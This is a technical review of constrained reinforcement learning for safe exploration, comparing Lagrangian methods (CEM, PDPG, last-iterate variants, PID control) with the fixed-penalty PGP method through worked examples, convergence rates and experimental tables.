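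The policy step must account for how the pseudo-reward changes with the policy. At the optimal multiplier of $\ln(32/9)\approx1.269$, entropy minus the multiplier penalty has a unique maximum at shares of 0.4 for waiting, 0.3 for going and 0.15 for each field action. If the robot holds its rewards fixed at their values for these shares, waiting earns $-\ln0.4\approx0.916$ per step. Going earns 1.204 and a field action earns $1.897-1.269\approx0.629$ after the penalty, so always going also averages 0.916 per step. An ordinary solver may therefore return "always go", which spends half its time in the field, even with the correct multiplier and rewards.

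Suppose instead that the robot finds the true maximum of entropy minus price in every round. The table compares two step sizes, both with a starting price of zero.

| Round | Price, $\alpha=10$ | Field share | Price, $\alpha=40$ | Field share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.369 | 0 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.333 | 2.78 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.314 | 0 | 0.369 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.306 | 2.78 | 0.207 |
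| 5 | 1.23 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.369 |

With $\alpha=10$ the robot settles at the cap, although every policy on the way there slightly exceeds it. With $\alpha=40$ the robot alternates between two policies forever. Their average field share is 0.288, which is within the cap, but one of the two exceeds it.

### CEM, a practical algorithm

CEM, the constrained exploration method of Yang and Spaan, applies this alternation to neural-network policies in continuous spaces. It maximizes the entropy of states alone. Each round of training runs as follows:

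1. The agent runs its current policy $\theta'$ for a batch of runs of $T$ steps and records the states and costs.
2. It averages the real, undiscounted cost of the runs, subtracts the limit $d$ and adds a multiple of the result to the multiplier, which it keeps at zero or above.
3. It estimates the state entropy that a slightly different policy $\theta$ would have, using nearest-neighbour distances between the recorded states. States that $\theta$ would visit more often count for more.
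4. It estimates how $\theta$ would change the discounted cost, from how much more future cost each recorded action brings than the policy's average action in the same state.
5. It takes gradient steps on the policy until the state distribution has moved a set KL divergence $\delta$ from where it started, then discards the batch.

The gradient steps reduce the loss

$$J(\theta)=-\hat H(\theta)+\eta\,\big[\bar g(\theta)-\bar g(\theta')\big],\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha_\pi\nabla J(\theta),$$

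where $\hat H$ is the estimated entropy, $\bar g$ the discounted cost and $\alpha_\pi$ the policy's step size. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would increase the loss.)

The bound $\delta$ defines a trust region, within which the old data still give reasonably good estimates for the new policy. Reweighting quickly becomes unreliable outside this region. If the new policy makes each of 50 successive actions in a run 10% more likely, the run's weight grows by a factor of $1.1^{50}\approx117$, and a few recorded runs can dominate the estimate.

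Yang and Spaan use a theorem to justify mixing discounted and real costs. It states that the two problems have the same solutions, with a rescaled multiplier, if the discounted excess cost is an increasing function of the real excess cost and both are zero together. They argue that this relation is approximately linear when runs are much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted version needs a multiplier ten times as large.

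Length alone isn't enough, though. As the electric-vehicle example showed, the approximation is poor for agents that can postpone their costs.

### What CEM's experiments and theory establish

Yang and Spaan ran each method with ten random seeds in each of their five environments. An unsafe interaction always cost 1.

| Environment | State dimensions | What the agent must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | A hazard in the middle of a room |
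| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far to the left |
| CartPole | 4 | Leaving a permitted region |
| PointGoal | 36 | A vase and several hazards |
| CarButton | 56 | A wrong button, fixed hazards and moving obstacles |

In the comparison with MEPOL and SAC-λ, only CEM combined wide coverage with safety in all five environments. Both versions of SAC-λ markedly improved their coverage in MountainCar and CartPole but not in BasicNav, PointGoal or CarButton. One version added a bonus for unfamiliar states, equal to $\ln(1+\rho)$ for a state at distance $\rho$ from its $k$th nearest neighbour. It generally reached higher state entropy than the other version.

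The results are good evidence that the alternation can work with neural networks, even with 56-dimensional states. The reported costs are averages over runs towards the end of training, so some policies, or some runs of the final policy, may have exceeded the limit. Yang and Spaan chose the number of neighbours $k$ by hand for each environment.

The convergence argument is weaker than the experiments. It relies on a 2021 theorem by Qin, Chen and Fan on constrained state densities, which requires the loss to be strongly convex in the density. Negative entropy is convex but not necessarily strongly convex. Yang and Spaan suggest adding a regularization term, but the published algorithm doesn't include one. They also treat the discounted cost as linear in the state density and assume that costs depend only on states.

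If each policy update comes within $\epsilon$ of the best response to the current multiplier, the final multiplier is within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon/\mu}$ of an optimal one, where $\mu$ measures the strength of the convexity. But $\epsilon$ is unknown when the policy is a neural network updated with a few local steps. The theorem also bounds the multiplier and the value of the dual problem but gives no separate bound on the cost of the last policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore classify CEM as a heuristic.

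### PDPG, with proofs about averages

Ying and colleagues prove more about a simpler algorithm, the Primal-Dual Projected Gradient method (PDPG). In each round, it takes one gradient step on the policy and one step on the multiplier. It handles any concave objective and convex limits, using the gradient of the whole Lagrangian as the pseudo-reward. It keeps the multiplier between zero and a ceiling one unit above the bound from Slater's condition. For the robot, using $\ln4$ as a crude upper bound on entropy, that ceiling is $1+\ln4/0.3\approx5.6$.

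After $T$ rounds with exact gradients, the policies' average shortfall from the optimum and the amount by which their average breaks the limit are both of order $T^{-1/3}$. An accuracy of 0.01 therefore takes on the order of a million rounds. The multiplier needs a small step size of $T^{-2/3}$, or 0.0001 for a million rounds. Larger steps would change the objective faster than the policy could adapt, and smaller ones would take too long to bring the multiplier to the right level.

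If the objective is strongly concave in the occupancy measure, the rate improves to $T^{-1/2}$, or about 10,000 rounds for the same accuracy. Entropy over state-action pairs is strongly concave, but entropy over states isn't, because shifting time from one field action to the other leaves it unchanged. In either case the designer has to smooth the entropy first, since the proofs assume that its slope doesn't change too abruptly.

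Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*, extend the method to gradients estimated from data. They list maximizing state entropy under a cost limit as one of its uses. The agent collects one run per round and combines it with earlier estimates, correcting for the change in policy. The method converges at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$ with or without strong concavity, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes on the order of $10^8$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

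A variant, PDPG-0, uses a slightly stricter limit, $R(\lambda)+\delta\le0$, with $\delta$ of order $T^{-1/3}$, or $T^{-1/2}$ under strong concavity. For large enough $T$, the tightening offsets the whole error, so the average violation is exactly zero and the convergence rate is unchanged. As with other tightened limits, the margin $\xi$ must be larger than $\delta$.

The proofs also require each small neighbourhood of parameter settings to correspond one-to-one with a set of occupancy measures. A network with more weights than independent visit shares can't satisfy this, because some nearby weight settings must produce the same visits. Ying and colleagues still used a network with two layers of 64 units in their experiment. The agent had to reach a target while keeping its occupancy measure within a distance of 0.2 of a demonstration's. There were two good routes, and the agent learned the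 one closer to the demonstration. The experiment tests a limit that isn't an additive cost, but its objective was an ordinary reward. The main evidence on PDPG with an entropy objective comes from a later comparison with a penalty method.

### How an average hides violations

PDPG's guarantee adds up the violations of all the policies and only then checks whether the total is positive:

$$\Big[\tfrac1T\sum_t R(\lambda_t)\Big]_+\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\tfrac1T\sum_t\big[R(\lambda_t)\big]_+,$$

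where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. A cautious policy can therefore cancel out a dangerous one.

For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for each step in the field and its field share is capped at 0.3. Its best response is to always go when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1 and always wait when the multiplier is above 1. Suppose the multiplier's step size is $\alpha=0.1$. When the robot goes, it is 0.2 over the cap, so the multiplier rises by 0.02 per round. When the robot waits, it is 0.3 under the cap, so the multiplier falls by 0.03 per round. The multiplier hovers around 1, and the robot goes in 60% of rounds. Its average field share is $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, so the average earns the best permitted reward and meets the limit exactly. Yet 60% of the policies spend half their time in the field, and the rest never leave the base. Reducing the step size doesn't help, and tightening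 the cap to 0.29 only reduces the proportion of "always go" policies to 58%.

In *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025) object that PDPG's guarantee doesn't ensure that any policy in the sequence is both nearly optimal and nearly within the limits.

A designer can deploy the average as a mixture, by storing the policies and choosing one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture meets the limit only on average over the random choice and takes a lot of memory. For example, a million networks with 5,000 weights each, at four bytes per weight, take up 20 gigabytes.

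Averaging the parameters instead gives a different policy. Suppose the robot goes with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a score. Scores of 7 and −7 correspond to almost always going and almost always waiting, and the two policies' average field share is 0.25. With the average score of 0, the robot goes with probability 1/2 and spends a third of its time in the field. This exceeds a cap of 0.3, which the two original policies satisfy on average.

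With a neural network, averaging the weights can fail even when the two policies are identical. For example, a network can compute the score from an input $x$ as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, which equals $x$. Swapping its two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, but each weight becomes the negative of what it was. Averaging the original and swapped networks therefore makes every weight zero, so the score is always 0.

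### Entropy leaves less room for cancellation

The objection is strongest for additive rewards, where alternating between extremes does not lower the average reward. Such alternation does lower the average entropy over state-action pairs. In the cycle with $\alpha=40$, the robot's two policies have entropies of 1.342 and 1.108. Their average is 0.07 below the constrained optimum of 1.297, so a guarantee that the average entropy is within 0.01 of the optimum rules out this cycle.

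For a limit on expected cost, this can be made precise. At the optimal price, any occupancy measure $\lambda$ scores at least $\mathrm{KL}(\lambda\,\|\,\lambda^*)$ less than the optimal one, $\lambda^*$. Averaging over training gives

$$\tfrac1T\sum_t\mathrm{KL}(\lambda_t\,\|\,\lambda^*)\;\le\;\Big(H^*-\tfrac1T\sum_tH(\lambda_t)\Big)+\eta^*\,\tfrac1T\sum_tR(\lambda_t).$$

PDPG guarantees that both terms on the right are small, so most policies are close to the optimum. If both averages are accurate to 0.001, the robot's average KL divergence is at most 0.0023. Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound differences in probability, then limits the typical difference in field share to about 0.034.

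This guarantee takes many more rounds to become useful. To bring the typical difference down to 0.01, the averages must be accurate to about 0.0001, which takes on the order of $10^8$ rounds at the $T^{-1/2}$ rate. The last policy could also still be one of the exceptions. But for this objective, a policy drawn at random from training is more reliable than the additive example suggests.

### Damping the price

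Oscillation is a familiar problem in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the policy breaks its limits when the multiplier adjusts too slowly. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so the multiplier is still low when a violation begins and stays high after the policy has become safe.

One remedy comes from control engineering. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced PID Lagrangian methods, which add two terms to the accumulated violations that set the Lagrange multiplier. One is proportional to the current violation, so the multiplier responds at once. The other depends on how fast the constrained quantity is changing, so the multiplier can rise before the policy reaches the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them.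 This reduced oscillation in simulated tasks, but the paper leaves real robots to future work.

Giving each state its own multiplier makes the problem harder. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a network that predicts these multipliers may wrongly assign high values to safe states near a hazard, which would keep an exploring agent from visiting them. The paper adds a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation immediately, while the multipliers are still adjusting.

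### Guarantees for the last policy

A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy that training produces. Recent work on constrained MDPs obtains such guarantees in two main ways. Regularized methods add action entropy to the reward, slightly penalize large multipliers, or do both, so that the best policy changes smoothly with the multiplier. Optimistic methods update the policy and the multiplier using a prediction of each other's next change, typically extrapolated from the last two gradients, which damps the cycling between them.

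Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bandit, a decision problem with a single state. One arm gives a reward of 1, and the other contributes 1 towards a constraint that requires an average of at least 0.7. The best policy therefore chooses the rewarding arm with probability 0.3. Over 1,000 rounds, an older primal-dual method called NPG-PD kept oscillating around this policy, while the new method settled.

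Their method adds action entropy with a temperature of $\tau=0.01$. At a price $\eta$ on the constraint, the best probability for the rewarding arm is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\eta-1)/\tau}}.$$

Without the entropy term, this probability would jump from 1 to 0 at $\eta=1$. With it, the probability falls from 88% to 12% as $\eta$ rises from 0.98 to 1.02, and equals 0.3 at $\eta \approx 1.0085$. A lower temperature makes the answer more accurate, but it also makes the probability more sensitive to $\eta$, so $\eta$ has to move in smaller steps. The penalty on the multiplier $\eta$ also shifts the answer slightly. If each pull is a separate one-step problem, the published settings give probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.69, which fall short of the constraint by 0.01.

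In larger problems, the simplest version of the method, dual descent, solves the whole entropy-regularized MDP for each value of the Lagrange multiplier before adjusting it. Lu and colleagues prove that a single policy update per multiplier value is also enough. The multiplier changes only a little in each round, so the best policy does too, and one update from the previous policy stays close to it. If the agent first solves the problem accurately at the starting multiplier, $K$ policy updates per multiplier value give a rate of $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^K}$. The exponent is 3.5 for $K=1$ and 2.75 for $K=2$, and approaches 2 as $K$ grows.

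The table compares several methods by the number of policy-gradient evaluations they need for accuracy $\epsilon$, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. The rates for older methods come from the comparison by Lu and colleagues, who also wrote *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026). "Coverage" means that every state must have a positive chance of being the starting state.

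| Method | Rate | At $\epsilon=0.01$ | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | $1/\epsilon^6$ | $10^{12}$ | One limit; coverage |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | Unclear | One limit; coverage; constants may be unbounded |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ | Episodes of fixed length |
| *Augmented Lagrangian Method* | $1/\epsilon^6$ | $10^{12}$ | Coverage; inner loop |
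| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $10^4$ | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, one update per price | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | $10^7$ | Accurate start |

Removing the coverage assumption would matter a great deal for exploration. Yang and Spaan point out that maximizing state entropy is pointless if a run can begin in any state, because the starting distribution already covers the state space.

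The experiments don't test this advantage, however, because their uniform starting distributions satisfy the coverage assumption. Lu and colleagues used a cliff world with 21 states and a treasure hunt with 25. After they tuned every method, theirs converged fastest and without oscillation. The main rates also assume exact values for each policy. When a limited set of features represents the policy, the approximation error has to be of order $\epsilon^4$, or $10^{-8}$ for an accuracy of 0.01. All these guarantees allow the final policy to exceed the limit by about $\epsilon$, so a designer who can't accept any excess still has to tighten the limit.

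### Does any of this cover occupancy entropy?

The last-iterate results above are for additive rewards. Lu and colleagues use the fact that, when the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the reward and the weighted constraints add up to one fixed reward table. This leaves an MDP with action entropy, which has a soft Bellman equation and fast solvers. With occupancy entropy, the reward would change with the policy even if the multipliers were fixed, so the proof doesn't apply. Setting the external reward to zero doesn't help, because the agent would then maximize action entropy within the limits, and on the ladder that policy rarely reaches the top. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) extends last-iterate guarantees to agents that learn online, but its rewards and constraints are also additive.

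Occupancy entropy is strictly concave, so the best response already changes smoothly with the price without an added entropy term, as the robot's first price sequence showed. Fatkhullin and colleagues also use hidden convexity to prove that a policy is globally optimal if the Lagrangian's gradient with respect to the policy parameters is zero, the limit holds, and the multiplier is positive only when the limit binds. This requires a one-to-one correspondence between parameters and occupancy measures, in which a small change in one doesn't cause a large change in the other. A Lagrangian method that settles on a policy under these conditions has therefore found an optimal one, but PDPG's theory doesn't guarantee that PDPG settles.

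Fatkhullin and colleagues give last-iterate guarantees for a class of problems that includes safe entropy exploration, but without updating a Lagrange multiplier in the usual way. One of their algorithms repeatedly solves a modified problem in which both the objective and the constraint include a quadratic penalty for moving away from the current policy. If the penalty is large enough, both become convex in the parameters. An inner loop then reduces the constraint violation whenever it exceeds a threshold and improves the objective otherwise. The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't require Slater's condition, so it can handle an imitation constraint with zero tolerance.

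The guarantee assumes exact, bounded gradients, so entropy again needs smoothing. The numerical tests covered curve fitting and geometric programming but not reinforcement learning. The method of Wolf and colleagues replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. It has a last-iterate guarantee for occupancy entropy when gradients are estimated from an agent's own runs, and Lin and colleagues give its sample count as $1/\epsilon^6$.

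## Does a fixed penalty work better than an adjusted multiplier?

Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), the method of Wolf and colleagues, has no multiplier to adjust. The designer chooses one coefficient $\beta$ before training, and the agent minimizes

$$-H(\lambda)+\beta\,[R(\lambda)]_+^2,$$

where $[R]_+$ is the violation, equal to $R$ if the policy breaks the limit and zero otherwise. In tests, PGP's late policies kept to their limits much more consistently than those of PDPG, the Lagrangian method with guarantees about averages. The evidence for penalties in general is weaker, because Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with no other constrained method.

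In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) use a small example to explain why fixed coefficients have a poor reputation. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and $\pi/2$, and the task is to minimize $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5. The answer is $x=\pi/6$. With a fixed coefficient $c$, the designer instead minimizes $\cos x+c\sin x$, which has its minimum at $\pi/2$ for $c<1$ and at 0 for $c>1$, so no value of $c$ gives the right answer. A squared penalty on the violation does much better. With $\beta=100$, the minimum of $\cos x+\beta[\sin x-0.5]_+^2$ is at $\sin x\approx0.503$. Ramirez and colleagues accordingly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

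One of their objections still partly applies to PGP. They warn that a designer can relax a requirement by lowering a coefficient, and that the change will look like routine tuning. PGP's formula states the limit, but how much the final policy violates it depends on $\beta$.

### Two pseudo-rewards from one batch

Each round of PGP has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of $B$ runs.
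2. It estimates the occupancy measure $\lambda$ once from the whole batch.
3. It computes one pseudo-reward for the entropy and another for the penalty.
4. It estimates a policy gradient for each from the same runs, adds them with weight $\beta$ on the penalty, and takes one step.

If the limit is on an expected cost $c$, the combined pseudo-reward is

$$-\ln\lambda(s,a)-1-2\beta\,[R(\lambda)]_+\,c(s,a).$$

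In PGP, the factor $2\beta[R]_+$ acts as a multiplier that depends only on the current violation, so it is zero when the policy exactly meets the limit. A Lagrangian multiplier can still be positive at that point because it adds up past violations.

The base-field robot therefore always overshoots a cap of 0.3 on field time. At the cap, each extra unit of field time still adds entropy at a rate of 1.27. The robot settles where this gain has fallen to the penalty's price, at the share $x$ that satisfies

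$$2\ln(1-2x)-\ln\frac{x^2}{2}=2\beta\,(x-0.3).$$

| $\beta$ | Field share | Overshoot | Price | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.063 | 0.13 | 1.342 |
| 10 | 0.334 | 0.034 | 0.68 | 1.330 |
| 100 | 0.306 | 0.006 | 1.17 | 1.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.301 | 0.0006 | 1.26 | 1.298 |

With $\beta=1$, the penalty barely changes the robot's behaviour. For large $\beta$, the overshoot is roughly the optimal multiplier divided by $2\beta$. A designer who knew the multiplier could cancel the overshoot by tightening the cap. For example, with $\beta=100$ and a cap of 0.2937, the robot would settle at 0.3.

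### Why reusing the batch causes bias

The agent has to estimate its violation, and the estimation errors don't average out because the penalty applies only above the cap. Suppose the robot spends exactly 0.3 of its time in the field, which is the cap, but its estimates of that share are normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The penalty's effective multiplier is positive when the estimate is above the cap and zero otherwise. With $\beta=100$, it averages about 1.6, although it would be zero without estimation errors. This is more than the optimal multiplier of 1.27, so the noise pushes the robot slightly below the cap.

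Using the same runs to estimate both the weight and the gradient it multiplies adds another error, because the two estimates are then correlated. Separate batches would remove the correlation, but they would need more data and wouldn't correct the average weight.

Wolf and colleagues bound the combined bias without assuming that the penalty weight and the gradient are independent. For any fixed pseudo-reward, the gradient estimate is correct on average, apart from the effect of cutting runs short. The remaining bias comes from errors in the pseudo-reward and is at most their average size times the largest factor by which the gradient formula can magnify them. With $B$ runs, that average size falls as $1/\sqrt B$, so four times as many runs halve this bound. Cutting runs off after $T$ steps adds a bias that shrinks almost as fast as $\gamma^T$.

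A large $\beta$ magnifies the errors, though. The bias bound grows roughly in proportion to $\beta$, so making $\beta$ ten times as large requires about 100 times as many runs per batch to keep the same bound.

### From the penalty to the violation

A policy can have a good penalized score and still break the limit, because the extra entropy pays for part of the penalty. Let $s=[R(\lambda)]_+$ be its violation and $H^*$ the best entropy within the limit. Suppose training has brought the penalty gap down to $\delta$:

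$$H^*-H(\lambda)+\beta s^2\le\delta.$$

The optimal multiplier $\eta^*$ limits how much entropy a violation can buy. By strong duality, $H(\lambda)-\eta^*R(\lambda)\le H^*$ for every policy, so $H(\lambda)-H^*\le\eta^*s$. Substituting this into the first inequality gives $\beta s^2-\eta^*s\le\delta$, and solving the quadratic gives

$$s\le\frac{\eta^*+\sqrt{(\eta^*)^2+4\beta\delta}}{2\beta}.$$

For the robot with a gap of 0.01, the bound is 0.134 for $\beta=10$, 0.018 for $\beta=100$ and 0.004 for $\beta=1{,}000$. Once $\beta$ is large, the bound falls only as $\sqrt{\delta/\beta}$. To reach a violation of $\varepsilon$, Wolf and colleagues therefore make $\beta$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and the gap proportional to $\varepsilon$. Their formula for the coefficient is

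$$\beta=\frac{(\eta^*+1)\big(\eta^*+\sqrt{(\eta^*)^2+2}\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the robot with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about 720. But the designer usually doesn't know $\eta^*$, and using the upper bound of 4.3 from Slater's condition instead gives about 4,700. PGP thus avoids learning the multiplier during training, but choosing $\beta$ by the theory still requires an estimate of the multiplier.

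### The last-iterate theorem

The penalized objective is convex in the occupancy measure, so the hidden-convexity argument for unconstrained entropy also applies here. Wolf and colleagues use it to prove that PGP's final policy has an expected violation of at most $\varepsilon$ and an expected entropy within $\varepsilon$ of $H^*$. Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates with $1/\varepsilon^4$ runs each, or $1/\varepsilon^6$ in total. For an accuracy of 0.01, that is $10^{12}$ runs, compared with about $10^8$ for PDPG's weaker guarantee about averages.

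The expectations in the theorem average over the randomness of training. An unusually safe training run can't offset an unsafe one, because the theorem includes only positive violations. If the expected violation is 0.01, the chance that training ends with a violation of 0.1 or more is at most 10%. Entropy errors could cancel across runs, but only slightly, because a policy can exceed $H^*$ only by breaking the limit.

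The theorem assumes a smooth objective, a smooth convex limit and strong duality with a finite multiplier, but it doesn't need Slater's condition. In Haviv's example, no policy can do better than the limit of 0.125, but a finite multiplier still exists because the limit is linear. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that must copy a reference exactly under a KL limit, because no finite multiplier enforces that limit.

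Entropy again needs smoothing. Wolf and colleagues show that smoothing preserves the $1/\varepsilon^6$ rate but multiplies the bound by roughly the cube of the number of state-action pairs, or about a million for 100 pairs.

### Must the agent be able to start anywhere?

Wolf and colleagues verify the theorem's assumptions about the policy's parameters only for softmax policies in finite problems where an episode can start in any state. Lu and colleagues call coverage assumptions like this one about starting states impractical.

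Maximizing state entropy can still be useful when a run can start anywhere, if some starts are very unlikely. Yang and Spaan's objection that it is pointless in that setting is therefore too strong. Suppose an agent begins in one particular state 99% of the time, and the other 1% of starts are spread evenly over all 100 states. Every state is a possible start, but an agent that never moves has a state entropy of about 0.10, far below the maximum of 4.61, so there is still plenty to explore.

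The guarantee gets weaker as these starts become rarer. Its proof requires a minimum share of time for every state-action pair, and this minimum is proportional to the smallest starting probability. With uniform starts over 100 states, four actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the minimum is about $5\times10^{-11}$ if the policies can be nearly deterministic, to an accuracy of 0.01. The corresponding constant is about $2\times10^{10}$, and its square appears in the bounds on both the number of updates and the batch size. In the example with 1% random starts, the constant is 100 times larger. It also grows if the designer allows policies closer to deterministic as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and the $1/\varepsilon^6$ rate doesn't include this growth.

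Coverage can conflict with the safety limit. If runs start in a hole with probability $p$, every policy spends at least $(1-\gamma)p$ of its discounted time there. The strict limit in Wolf and colleagues' grid world allows about one step in 50,000, so with $\gamma=0.99$ no policy could meet it if more than 0.2% of runs started in holes. A limit that allows no time in holes rules out coverage.

The proof probably doesn't need coverage, which it uses only to keep every share above a positive minimum. If each action has a minimum probability, every state the agent can reach also has a minimum share, even from a single starting state. But that minimum can be tiny. On the ladder with ten rungs, if the agent may climb with a probability as low as 0.001, the probability of ten climbs in a row can be $10^{-30}$. Replacing coverage with a minimum action probability would keep a guarantee in principle,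 but the guarantee's constants would be useless for choosing a training budget.

### Late policies in two tests

Wolf and colleagues tested PGP on the grid world with four holes and on SafeCartpole, a simulated cart with a hanging pole. The cart must stay within two units of the centre of its track. To explore the pole's full range of motion, the agent has to swing it up by pushing the cart back and forth within this space.

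They examined the policies from the last 1,000 training rounds for each of ten random seeds in the grid world, and from the last 500 rounds for each of five seeds in SafeCartpole. This gave 10,000 and 2,500 saved policies per method.

| Share of late policies | PGP | PDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, violation at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world, violation at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| SafeCartpole, violation at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
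| SafeCartpole, violation at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| SafeCartpole, swing-up for more than 1 step | 87.2% | 59.5% |
| SafeCartpole, swing-up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

PGP had a better safety record than PDPG without exploring less. In SafeCartpole, it swung the pole up and kept it there more often than PDPG. Its early policies concentrated on the swing-up, later ones explored symmetrically in both directions, and the last ones used almost all the permitted track, which let them raise the pole sooner. In the grid world, PGP's entropy was only slightly below that of an agent without a limit, while PDPG kept oscillating around the limit.

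SafeCartpole takes 100 steps per second, so the 60-step threshold is 0.6 seconds of a ten-second run. In the grid world, each step in a hole has a cost of 50. With visit shares that add up to one, the threshold violation of 0.01 corresponds to about one step in 4,500 in a hole, which is rare but about 11 times the permitted amount.

The policies from one training run also resemble each other, so the 10,000 grid-world policies are much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent runs. About one in 13 of PGP's late grid-world policies still exceeded the limit by more than 0.01. A designer who can measure costs accurately could test several late policies and keep a good one. This would help PDPG more than PGP because PDPG has more bad policies to discard.

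### A tuned baseline, but only one

Wolf and colleagues ran the baseline themselves, which risks poor tuning, but they made a serious effort in the grid world. They searched seven step sizes for the policy, seven for the multiplier, seven momentum settings and three batch sizes. They left the variance-reduction scheme of Ying and colleagues out of the published comparison because it brought no improvement. In SafeCartpole, both methods used the same policy network, density model, amount of data and number of seeds.

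The only other baseline in the grid world was PGP with $\beta=0$, which ignores the limit. The tests did not include CEM, the tightened version of PDPG, or a multiplier under PID control. PID control is the most important omission, because it was designed to reduce the kind of oscillation that hurt PDPG. The tests therefore show that PGP is more stable than plain PDPG, but not that a fixed penalty is better than a well-controlled multiplier.

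Neither test fully matches the theory. The grid has one starting tile, so it lacks the coverage that Wolf and colleagues use to verify their assumptions. The theorem covers only finite spaces, but SafeCartpole has continuous states and actions. In SafeCartpole, the agent fits a mixture of 16 bell curves to its state visits, and a second neural network reduces the noise in the gradient.

### Choosing the coefficient

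In practice, PGP worked with a much wider range of coefficients than the theory suggests. Once $\beta$ was large enough to enforce the grid-world limit, raising it further barely changed the final entropy, but training took longer.

| $\beta$ in the grid world | Rounds until convergence |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |

Raising $\beta$ by a factor of 20,000 made training take about 4.5 times as long. In SafeCartpole, coefficients from 10 to 200 gave average final entropies between 787 and 826 on the paper's scale. The standard deviations were above 200, so these differences are too small to favour any of the values.

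The theory predicts a stronger effect because a large $\beta$ makes the objective curve sharply near the limit. For the robot, the curvature with respect to field time at the cap is about $16.7+2\beta$, or 37 with $\beta=10$ and 217 with $\beta=100$. A plain gradient step on field time must be about six times smaller with $\beta=100$ to avoid jumping back and forth across the cap. The smaller step also slows progress where the penalty is zero.

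A penalty coefficient can only be interpreted alongside the units of the limit. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they tested coefficients 25 times as large and concluded that $\beta$ should vary inversely with the scale of the cost. This keeps the violation roughly constant in cost units, but each unit now represents 25 times as many steps in holes. Because the penalty squares the cost, $\beta$ would have to be $25^2=625$ times as large to keep the excess time in holes about the same. Designers should therefore check the behaviour they care about directly, since $R$ can be small merely because the units have changed.

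### Exact penalties

An exact penalty, $\beta[R]_+$, removes the robot's overshoot if $\beta$ is above the optimal multiplier of 1.27. The penalty's slope jumps from zero to $\beta$ at the cap. With such a $\beta$, exceeding the cap adds more penalty than entropy, so the robot's best field share is exactly 0.3. With $\beta=1$, the penalty is too weak and the share is 0.316.

The jump makes the solution harder to find. When field time is just below the cap, the gradient pushes the robot to spend more time in the field, and when it is just above, the gradient pushes the robot to spend less. With a fixed step size, the robot keeps crossing the cap, and a larger $\beta$ moves it further back each time. A noisy estimate of field time can also switch the whole penalty on or off. The quadratic penalty rises smoothly from zero, and the proof for PGP depends on this smoothness.

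Wolf and colleagues analyse both penalties for problems with exact gradients. They use a different algorithm, which solves a series of subproblems that keep each new policy close to the last. The table gives the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Objective and limit | Penalty | Size of $\beta$ | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Quadratic | Order of $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
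| Not smooth | Exact | Constant | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Not smooth | Quadratic | Order of $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ |

Their formula for the exact penalty coefficient, $2\eta^*+2$, gives about 4.5 for the robot, whatever accuracy is required. If the problem already has kinks, an exact penalty adds little difficulty and avoids the large coefficient that a quadratic penalty needs. If the problem is smooth, the quadratic penalty keeps it smooth.

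### Barriers, projections and augmented Lagrangians

Other methods also avoid a slowly adjusted multiplier. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reviews several designed for ordinary rewards. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) approximates the reward and cost near the current policy, then finds the best small step that meets the approximate limit. If no such step exists, it only reduces the cost. A variant, PCPO, first improves the reward and then projects the policy back to the nearest one that meets the approximate limit. Both methods depend on an accurate approximation and need second-order calculations that are computationally demanding for large networks.

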